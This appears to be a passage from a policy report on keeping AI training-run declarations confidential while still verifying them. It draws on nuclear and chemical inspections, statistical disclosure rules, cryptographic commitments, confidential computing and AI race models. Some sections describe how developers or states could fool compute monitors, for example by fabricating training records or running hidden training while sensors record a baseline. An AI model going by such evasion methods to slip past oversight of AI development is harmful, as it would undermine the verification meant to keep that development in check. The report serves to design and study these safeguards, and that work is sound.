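Nuclear agreements also use managed access. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed it at missile bases and support facilities. Under a newer protocol to the IAEA's agreements, a country can ask for limits on access to protect commercially sensitive information, provided the agency can still establish that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

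Inspection bodies can protect confidential information most easily when it is kept apart from the evidence they need. An inspector can test a chemical plant for nerve agent without reading its customer list. In a data centre, the same computers hold both the evidence of a training run and the developer's methods, so logging them off to protect the methods would leave little to inspect. Inspectors could still count the chips and trace the cables, which would confirm the size of the cluster but not how much computing it had done. Cryptographic techniques might let them check the rest of the declaration without reading the underlying data.

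Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI inspector may also have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which is harder than checking whether a chemical is present. A yes or no answer would be hard to justify without revealing how the model performed.

### Spies in the Iraq inspections

The best-documented abuse of an international inspection body took place in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments. In January 1999, American officials told the *New York Times* that US spies had worked undercover on its teams.

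That March the *Washington Post*, citing government employees and documents, described a three-year operation in which American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. They used the antennas to intercept Iraqi military communications and did not tell UNSCOM.

The spying is well established because the evidence came from the US government, which carried it out. How the government used the intercepts is less certain. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, said that information from the inspections had helped American planners choose targets for the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The US government maintained that its intelligence support was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons.

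UNSCOM's inspectors never went back to Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff had to be UN employees. This removed the most direct way for a government to place a spy among the inspectors, though a government could still try to recruit an employee.

### Leaks from the OPCW and the IAEA

The OPCW's most serious known breach of confidentiality involved inspectors who disagreed with their colleagues. In April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, and the OPCW sent a team to investigate. In May 2019 a website published an internal assessment that someone had probably placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand, which would have suggested that Syrian rebels had staged the attack.

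OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the assessment's author, "Inspector A", had secretly engaged university professors to help write it. He had given them a USB drive containing Highly Protected material and exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account. "Inspector B" had kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation. The investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had sent the document to the website.

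Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) names the two men as Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan and reports that the OPCW censured both in 2020. Whelan appealed to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him 20,000 euros. The ruling weakens the one formal sanction in the case, though it did not endorse Whelan's account of Douma.

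Both inspectors thought the organisation had reached the wrong conclusion, and the rules gave them no approved way to say so in public. Neither seems to have been selling secrets. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if an inspector believed that colleagues were ignoring a dangerous training run. Al-Bab also argues that secrecy left the OPCW exposed to conspiracy theories, because it did not explain how its experts had reached their conclusions.

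Member states have also tried to obtain the OPCW's confidential information. According to Al-Bab, four Russian intelligence agents were caught in April 2018 trying to hack into its wifi from a car park next door. A day later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. He suggested that the chemical BZ had poisoned Skripal, but the laboratory had found BZ in a control sample that the OPCW had included to test the laboratory's work. A government that obtained part of an AI declaration could make a similar mistake, for instance by reading a training run's planned end date as a launch date.

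Reports that the IAEA sends to its members leak so often that newspapers routinely cite them. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog raises proliferation fears over Iran sites* (June 2026) quoted a report on Iran the week before the Board of Governors was due to discuss it. The article gave the agency's estimate that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the American strikes of June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, has posted full copies of such reports for years.

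The leaks certainly happened, but outsiders usually don't learn who was responsible. Dozens of delegations receive each report, and some may want it made public. The reports contain the agency's findings rather than a country's full declarations, so the leaks aren't proof that the underlying files are insecure. Still, they suggest that an AI body should assume anything it sends to all its members will become public.

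Publicity can also make a dispute harder to settle, because each side finds it harder to change its position once an accusation is public. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019 that governments should raise doubts about compliance early and, where possible, in private.

### Iran's accusations in 2025

In 2025 the IAEA and Iran accused each other of misusing confidential information, the agency first. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that a confidential agency report of 31 May cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents. Iran called the accusation "slanderous" and said the agency had offered no proof.

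The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, repeated the charge at a press conference on 9 June and said the episode happened "a few years ago", according to NDTV's *Iran obtaining IAEA documents is bad, shows poor cooperation, Grossi says*. Some outside support comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in 2022 that files Israel had taken from a Tehran archive in 2018 included confidential agency records, which Iranian officials had used to prepare for inspectors' questions. An inspection body therefore has to protect its own analysis from the country it is inspecting, as well as that country's secrets from everyone else.

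Iran's accusation came a day after the press conference. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source* relays an Iranian news agency's report, which cited an unnamed Iranian intelligence official. The official alleged that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel and had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

The documents that Iranian media published do not establish this. They include a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting, more than three years before he became Director General. Iran International, a London-based Persian-language broadcaster, describes others as emails between the ambassador and an academic about panel discussions. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, regards the material as public records and routine correspondence.

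Israel could also have learned scientists' names elsewhere. In 2007, 13 years before Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated, the UN Security Council published a sanctions list that included him, the best known of the scientists. Iran International reports that in September 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry showed private photographs of Grossi's family, which it said came from Israeli intelligence and proved that Israel spied on everyone, including Grossi. If Israel was spying on the head of the agency, it might have obtained Iran's letters without anyone at the agency handing them over.

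Public evidence has not confirmed the allegation that IAEA staff passed secrets to Israel. In a separate complaint after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to Grossi that failing to condemn the attack could make him an accomplice. Eslami was accusing Grossi of taking sides rather than of leaking information.

In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Al-Monitor reports that a year after the strikes, inspectors still had not been able to verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. The war was probably the main reason, but the unproven accusations gave Iranian politicians another argument for keeping inspectors out.

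### The bioweapons protocol

Fear of losing commercial secrets can also stop an inspection body from being created. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from some laboratories and factories and allowed visits to check those declarations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

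The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against visits to sites that nobody suspected of wrongdoing. They feared, among other things, that a single sample taken from a site could contain a valuable microbe, which a competitor could then grow.

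Commercial secrecy was one of several reasons, and probably not enough on its own, because European governments with large drug industries supported the protocol. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Visits might have exposed such work, so the American government had its own reasons to keep inspectors out.

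The draft's basic promise of confidentiality was almost identical to the one in the chemical convention, which the US Senate had approved four years earlier. The American chemical industry had helped design that convention's inspections and lobbied for its approval. This suggests that an AI inspection body would need to involve developers in deciding what inspectors could see, because copying a successful confidentiality clause would not be enough to win their support.

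### What proposed AI bodies would do

No international body yet receives training-run declarations, but several proposals describe one. Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and suggests that developers or data-centre operators could file confidential hardware inventories, modelled on the agency's physical inventory listing. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now because it needs a central authority with the power to demand the reports.

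The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would create such an authority. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP.

Under the proposal, many universities and small companies would have to seek approval, because 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 at the prices used for the invented run. The leading developers would have no frontier runs to declare, so competitors would learn little about their next products. Declarations would still show where a country's chips were, because the proposal bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The institute acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

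Another version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up an agency called the ISIA. Article XIII lets the ISIA test declared models at its own facilities or at monitored ones. Other governments could learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they would not get access to the model without the owner's permission.

The same article lets the Director-General share detailed information with governments or the public if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Since the treaty's purpose is to reduce that chance, the exception could cover almost any disclosure. It resembles the clause that would have let an American official release companies' reports in the interest of national defence. The IAEA's standard agreement gives its Director General no comparable freedom.

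*Article X* covers inspections of suspected sites. A majority of the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, and the country being inspected would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Both that country and the country that requested the inspection would approve the team. Inspectors would tell the Council only what was relevant to the treaty. The OPCW has a similar rule, but in MIRI's other version of the treaty the Council begins with only the United States and China as members, so anything inspectors reported about one would go directly to its main rival.

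Article X also protects whistleblowers who report violations to the ISIA or to any government that has joined the treaty. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory could lawfully take evidence of a secret training run to the US government. This might expose cheating that an agency had missed or ignored. It would also give intelligence services a lawful way to receive a rival's secrets, since the engineer might hand over far more than evidence of a violation.

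Past agreements offer some guidance on who should inspect. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several countries, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, and an international body inspected in the rest.

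International bodies also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging suspected cheats, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. However, the sample is small, and the data describe mechanisms as written, which may go unused. For example, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

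The two groups that worked with these data make different recommendations. Chennery and colleagues would start with agreements between governments and laboratories, and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. For any treaty among many countries, Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

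The choice of inspector also determines who has to keep the secret. If American and Chinese officials inspected each other's data centres, the rival government would immediately learn whatever they saw, and confidentiality rules could only keep it from third parties. An international inspectorate could withhold details from both governments, provided that its staff worked only for the inspectorate. UNSCOM was formally an international body, but some of the experts on loan to it were working for a government.

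### Speed, numbers and staff

AI information loses much of its commercial value within months, so punishing leaks is less useful. After the Douma document appeared online, the OPCW took almost nine months to publish its findings. If someone leaked the declaration of the invented run in January, an investigation that took as long would finish in October, after the model's expected launch in August. By then the developer would have lost whatever advantage the secret gave it.

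Some secrets are easier to keep because they are sensitive only briefly. A body that learned of the run in January would have to protect the launch date for about seven months, well within the five years covered by the OPCW's secrecy agreements. Those agreements would be less adequate for a cluster's address, because the cluster could still be in use after they expired. An AI body could therefore delete dates soon after a launch and focus its long-term security on locations and data methods.

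Inspection rules for AI would also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Governments and companies would have to renegotiate what inspectors could see with each revision of the rules.

Leaving names off the files, as the OPCW does where it can, would hide very little because there are so few frontier AI developers. The small number also weakens the case for the OPCW's rule that every member sees every declaration. Many countries have chemical plants, so many governments both give and receive information. The United States and China would supply most of the sensitive AI declarations, and nearly 200 other governments could read them while declaring little themselves. The IAEA's practice of showing other members mainly the problem cases would suit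 AI better. A body that receives only a few dozen declarations a year could also let only a handful of people read each one, which would make a leak easier to trace.

Staffing is the hardest part for an AI inspectorate to copy. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, and already loses expertise as a result. An AI inspector who left for a developer could earn several times as much, so a written censure or a ban on returning would do little to deter them from breaching confidentiality.

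If former inspectors had to take a year's paid leave before joining a developer, most of the launch dates they remembered would have passed by the time they started. The body might instead borrow experts from companies or governments, as UNSCOM did, but those experts would return to their employers knowing what competitors had declared.

Employing specialists directly would be expensive by the standards of international organisations. Fifty people at industry salaries would cost between $25 million and $150 million a year, though even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $700 million cost of the hypothetical training run.

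## Can declarations reveal less by being aggregated, delayed or sealed?

Confidentiality rules protect a declaration only while everyone who has read it keeps it confidential. A receiving body could also limit the information available by publishing only totals, publishing after a delay, or accepting sealed declarations, whose contents a developer commits to cryptographically on one date and reveals later. Each method makes it harder to check that developers are following the rules.

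### Publishing only totals

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they publish the output of an industry with only a few companies. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a disclosure if released data let someone learn anything new about a person or organisation, even just an estimate. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen) sets out, for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, three rules that offices commonly use to test a total.

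The minimum-count rule blocks a total with too few contributors, often fewer than three. If there are only two, each can find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls such a contributor an "internal attacker". The dominance rule blocks a total if the largest one or two contributors account for too much of it. The p-percent rule blocks a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent.

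Suppose three companies use 6, 5 and 1 units of compute, and a regulator publishes the total of 12. The second company can subtract its own 5 to learn that the other two used 7 between them, so the largest used at most 7. That limit is within 17% of the true figure of 6. The smallest company learns only that the other two used 11 between them. The second-largest contributor can always make the closest estimate of the largest, so the p-percent rule checks how close that estimate would be.

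The table shows how the rules apply to this example and to Epoch AI's estimates of the chips used by five leading developers at the end of 2025. The limits are typical examples, since each office chooses its own.

| Rule | Compute of 6, 5 and 1 | Chips of five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Pass | Pass |
| Largest contributor below 60% | Pass (50%) | Pass (28%) |
| Largest two below 85% | Fail (92%) | Pass (54%) |
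| No estimate closer than 20% | Fail (17%) | Pass (161%) |

The p-percent rule assumes that contributors know nothing about one another, which is often untrue in AI. If the smallest company rents its chips from the second largest, the second largest already knows the smallest company's figure of 1 and can work out the largest company's figure of 6 exactly. Google could be in this position as a supplier to other developers.

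Disclosing the five developers' total chip count would still be fairly safe. Google DeepMind could estimate OpenAI's count by subtracting its own count and Epoch AI's estimates for the other three developers from the total. If the errors in those estimates are independent, the result would be uncertain by about 700,000 chips either way. Epoch AI's direct estimate for OpenAI is already more precise, at about 500,000 either way.

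A total for training runs is harder to protect because there are so few runs. If five companies each do one or two frontier runs a year, together they finish about two a quarter. Many quarterly totals would therefore fail even the minimum-count rule, and the regulator would have to publish annual totals instead.

Withholding a figure may not hide it either. If a regulator publishes 12 units for all models and 9 for language models, anyone can work out that the remaining models took 3. To prevent this, the regulator would have to withhold another figure, which statisticians call secondary suppression.

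Totals can also hide a large increase at one company, which is what a rival government most wants to know about. If the largest company in the example went from 6 units to 9 while the second fell from 5 to 2, the total would still be 12, and no one outside the regulator would notice that the largest company had increased its training by half.

### Adding errors or using broad bands

A regulator could also add a random error to the total before publishing it. To hide whether the largest company used 6 units or none, the error would have to be about 6 units, half the total. If 1,000 companies had used 6 units each, an error of that size would change the total by only 0.1%. The method therefore works well for a census but badly for frontier AI. Publishing every quarter also weakens the protection. If compute stays steady and the regulator adds a new random error each time, averaging four quarterly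 totals halves the typical error.

Declaring compute in broad bands avoids false figures. A developer might declare only that a run took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost between $140 million and $1.4 billion at the prices used for the invented run. That range is about as precise as the estimates Epoch AI grades "confident", but a competitor would have it before the model went on sale.

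Bands provide less assurance if the receiving body sees nothing else. It couldn't tell a run of 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP from one eight times the size. If its training compute grew fivefold a year, a developer could stay in the same band for 17 months. When it moved up a band, competitors could guess that its latest run was not far above the boundary. A body that receives exact figures and publishes only bands can tell such runs apart, but it has to protect the exact figures.

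### The withdrawn US safe harbour

Competition authorities also worry that companies that know one another's output and costs could coordinate and raise prices. For many years, US authorities treated some exchanges of data as safe under a policy for health care that they later applied more widely. According to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), the data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25% of any statistic. The statistics also had to prevent recipients from identifying the source of a particular figure.

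Five equal companies would have 20% each, so the 25% limit leaves little room for one to be larger than the rest. The total for the five AI developers' chips would break that limit, because OpenAI accounts for 28% of it and Google DeepMind for 26%.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023. Doha Mekki, a senior official there, argued that having five participants does not make an exchange safe, especially if together they hold a large market share. Mekki also warned that AI makes data older than three months more valuable to competitors, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*. Both objections apply to frontier AI, where a few companies do most of the training and have the best tools for analysing old data.

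The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew the policy, and JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* pointed out that this left it unclear what the authorities would now accept. In December 2024 the two agencies scrapped their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors too, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They extended the comment deadline to 21 May, which the law firm Pillsbury took as a sign that they were still gathering information.

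This gap should matter little to a regulator that collects declarations by law and publishes a total, because that involves no agreement among competitors. It matters more to developers that want to pool their figures voluntarily. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which collected data from meat companies and returned it to them in aggregated form. The department had alleged that this helped the companies raise prices and cut output.

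### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

Publishing a compute figure late does little harm if the figure loses its value quickly. If the size of the world's largest training run grows fivefold a year, a run that matched the largest when it finished would be 67% of the size of the largest run three months later, 45% after six months and 20% after a year.

Actual runs don't follow the trend closely. Grok 4's is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of, although at that growth rate the largest run of December 2026 should be about ten times its size. A regulator that based its delay on the average growth rate could release a figure while it was still sensitive.

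Delay also shortens or removes the warning a declaration could give. If the developer discloses the invented 90-day run 180 days after it starts, everyone learns of it on 28 August, around the expected launch and three months after training ended. By then the developer could have copied the model to several data centres. Daley writes that a regime that detects a forbidden run this late "provides information, not a warning". A 30-day delay would leave governments 60 days to act before training finished, and a delay of 90 days or more would leave none.

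### Delaying publication but not the report

A regulator can avoid most of this problem by requiring prompt reports and publishing them later. US law has handled trials of new medical devices this way since 2007. The company running a trial must register it in a government database within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. If regulators have never approved or cleared the device, the entry normally stays hidden from the public until they do. Officials know about the trial while it is under way, but competitors can't use the database to find out what the company is developing.

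If the device never reaches the market, the entry can stay hidden indefinitely. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that had spent $700 million on a disappointing model and shelved it. It would also hide a powerful model that a developer kept for its own use, which the public might have more reason to know about. A fixed delay, such as the 18 months after which patent offices publish most applications, would prevent permanent secrecy but might reveal some plans too early.

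When the states involved are rivals, the body receiving a declaration may include the rival, so the two kinds of delay are harder to separate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes when a state commits to an account of what it did from when the other side can check that account. The state being checked usually wants a long gap, to protect its secrets. The other side wants a short one because a cheat could use the gap to get ahead, and it may also be less willing to stop its own training if the gap is long.

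Delaying publication does not protect a declaration in the receiving body's own files. A spy or a dishonest official could read it there from January to August, the most sensitive months for the invented run.

### How a sealed declaration works

A sealed declaration removes this danger, because the receiving body can't read it either. Cryptographers call the method a commitment. A developer could make one as follows:

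1. The developer writes the declaration: 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 1 March to 29 May, 20 trillion tokens.
2. It adds a long random number and keeps the number secret.
3. It puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length.
4. It sends only the string to the receiving body, which records the date.
5. Later, it hands over the declaration and the random number. The body applies the same hash function and checks that it gets the same string.

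Changing one digit of the declaration would produce a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that give the same string. With a 256-bit string, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The developer therefore can't alter the declaration after sending the string.

The random number is necessary because the entries are easy to guess. Suppose a competitor considers every compute figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP to two significant digits, every start date in a year, every length up to 200 days and every token count up to 100 trillion in whole trillions, which makes about 2 billion possible declarations. A single graphics card could hash them all within a minute, and the one whose hash matched the string would be the secret declaration. With a 256-bit random number included, the competitor would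 have to guess that number too, which is infeasible. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) explains that some digital identity documents use the same protection for fields that the holder chooses not to show.

### The proposal for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed sealed declarations as a way out of a deadlock in nuclear talks. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea could reasonably fear that the list would be used as a set of targets if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea's diplomats could bring a single string of characters to the first meeting, which would commit them to a full declaration without revealing any of it.

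Philippe and colleagues cover North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, so that it can open the entry for one site at a time. Each point has its own sealed entry, which describes the site there or records that there is none. A computer hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, has 18 levels. To open one entry, North Korea would show its contents and 18 of the intermediate strings. The United States could then check that the entry was part of the original declaration without learning anything about the other points.

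An entry can also have layers. The outer layer might give a site's type and status, and contain the hash of an inner layer that lists the site's warheads and nuclear material. North Korea could open the inner layer just before an inspection. Inspectors would supply a second random number for each entry, to prove that North Korea had prepared the entry recently instead of reusing an old one.

If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry showed a site, the two sides would plan an inspection. If the entry was empty, inspectors would visit the location to make sure nothing forbidden was happening. North Korea would therefore risk being caught with every site it left out. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that each new declaration include the hash of the previous one, so that a state can't quietly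 change its earlier declarations.

### Sealed declarations of training runs

For AI, the grid could have an entry for each data centre in each week. A country with 50 large data centres would seal 2,600 entries a year, most of them recording no large training run. Because the country would seal an entry whether or not a run took place, the number and timing of its submissions would reveal nothing about its runs. An inspector who suspected a run at one site in March could ask to see that site's four or five entries and leave the rest sealed.

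The seal proves that nobody has changed the declaration, but not that it was true, and officials can't act on it until someone opens it. A developer that sealed its plans in January and opened them in August would give governments no more warning than one that reported in August, and would show only that it hadn't invented its account afterwards. The rules would also have to punish a developer that refused to open a declaration, or claimed to have lost the random number needed to open it, as severely as one that lied.

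Later arms control designs try to let others check claims about sealed entries. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about sealed data is true without opening the data. A developer could use one to prove that its sealed compute figure was below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the proof would cover only the sealed figure, which could be false. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025) describes a state that seals a declaration of its missile silos and then shows that some are empty. Public random numbers determine which silos satellites photograph. Satellites can't see inside a data centre, so checking a training run needs other evidence.

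### Confirming a run without seeing the code

In confidential verification, an inspector learns whether a declaration is true without seeing the model, data or code behind it. Harack and colleagues describe a system with two data centres. The developer trains its model in one, which it owns, and approved equipment there produces a continuous stream of commitments to the data and code in use. The other is neutral, and both sides have inspected it. To prove a claim, the developer sends the real data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there check the data against the earlier commitments, run the agreed tests, release the results and delete the data.

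Many recent AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing that could support such tests. Baker and colleagues explain that both sides first examine a program and agree to it. Each then encrypts its data so that only this program, on a particular chip, can read it. The chip runs the program and signs the result, which may be only "pass" or "fail". This hides the developer's model from the inspector and the test questions from the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

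To check a compute figure, inspectors could repeat part of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a procedure in which the developer records hashes of the model's state as training proceeds. An inspector later picks a short stretch of the training, and a protected part of a computer loads the state from the start of that stretch, checks it against the recorded hash, repeats the calculations and compares the results. It allows small differences because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. Repeating 1% of the invented run would cost about $7 million. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further tests.

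Repeating a declared run can't show that the same chips did nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a device to address this. It would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre and send the inspector only the hashes. A simple optical splitter would let the developer check that nothing else was being sent. Later, the inspector would pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to examine.

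If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 records will miss the cheating only about 4% of the time, whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion. However, the device monitors only the data centre's connections to the outside world, so it could expose a developer that sent a secret model out of the building, but not one that trained the model and kept it inside.

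*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side repeat the declared work on chips it trusts and compare the results, so that neither has to rely on a processor the other might have tampered with. This matters because neither China nor the United States could easily accept the other's chips as neutral.

### How ready confidential verification is

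Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices attached to existing data centres might take only months to design and build. New features inside chips would take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these features and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Of the 20 mechanisms it rates, those that treaties need most are the least mature.

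The security features in today's chips are also unreliable against a determined state. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the protective technologies of Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Commercial use is more advanced, but for a much easier task than confirming a 90-day training run on 161,000 chips. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs finished models inside protected machines and lets outsiders check which version is running. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device, though they expect a demonstration version to need only a small team of engineers for a few months.

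Experiments with sensors are small as well. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests whether an inspector can check declared work from the electric current that a chip draws, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip. An operator could try to defeat the method by running hidden training while the inspector records what normal work looks like.

Even a perfect system of this kind would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Of the eight proposed AI agreements and verification plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include repeating declared work. Neither technique provides information about undeclared clusters.

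### What repeated answers reveal

Daley's requirement of filterability applies to all these systems. It means that a system's design, rather than inspectors' discretion, should keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else. Daley wants designers to specify what each channel could reveal beyond compliance, and to test what leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole regime could do this against a hostile state.

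Frequent power measurement fails this test. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who measured a chip's power use 1,000 times a second could extract data from it, even with Confidential Computing switched on. Averages over longer periods don't carry the same risk, but they can still show how much computing the chip has done.

Many designs protect secrets by letting only short answers out. This works well for a model's weights, because 3,200 yes-or-no answers amount to only 400 bytes, while a model with 11 trillion parameters could take up 11 terabytes. But the entries in a declaration are so short that a few answers can reveal most of what they contain. Suppose a rival knows that a run took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and may ask whether it exceeded any figure the rival names. By halving the range on a log scale each time, the rival could find the compute to within 8% in five questions.

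The parties could prevent this by agreeing on one threshold in advance and allowing no other question, but repeated answers would still reveal a run's dates. If a rival may ask every week whether a run above 10²⁶ FLOP is under way, the first and last yes show the weeks in which it started and ended. Limiting the rival to one question a quarter would make the dates less exact, but a 90-day run could then be almost over before the first yes. Better cryptography can't remove this conflict, because governments want to be warned when a large run starts, and competitors want the same information.

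## Does learning how close a rival is make a race more dangerous?

A developer that learns how close its rival is might take more risks or fewer. It may skip safety work to finish first if the rival is just behind, but it has time to be careful if the rival is far behind. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races, which let them change what the competitors know while keeping everything else the same.

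### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which harms every team equally.

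A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity, where enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum called µ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning safety, which often decides the race when µ is small but usually matters less than capability when µ is large.

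Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of safety choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own, under three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, each team knows every team's capability. For two teams, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

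| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team can't tell whether reducing safety would help. In the top row, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point but adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain only equals the loss, so neither team reduces safety.

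Armstrong and colleagues say in the paper's summary that danger grows as teams learn more about one another, but in the bottom row public information is safer than private. They acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper, suggesting that teams share more when enmity and µ are low and keep their knowledge secret when either is high.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the no-information condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer today can test its own models and compare them with those on sale. Declarations would therefore move developers from something like private information towards public information, and the race models differ most on the effect of that change.

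### A race in which luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Their model has two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, and a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. State A's chance of beating state B is

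exp(m × A's performance) ÷ [exp(m × A's performance) + exp(m × B's performance)]

Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If A leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its performance. As m grows without limit, the state that performs better always wins, and the model becomes the two-team version of the 2013 model.

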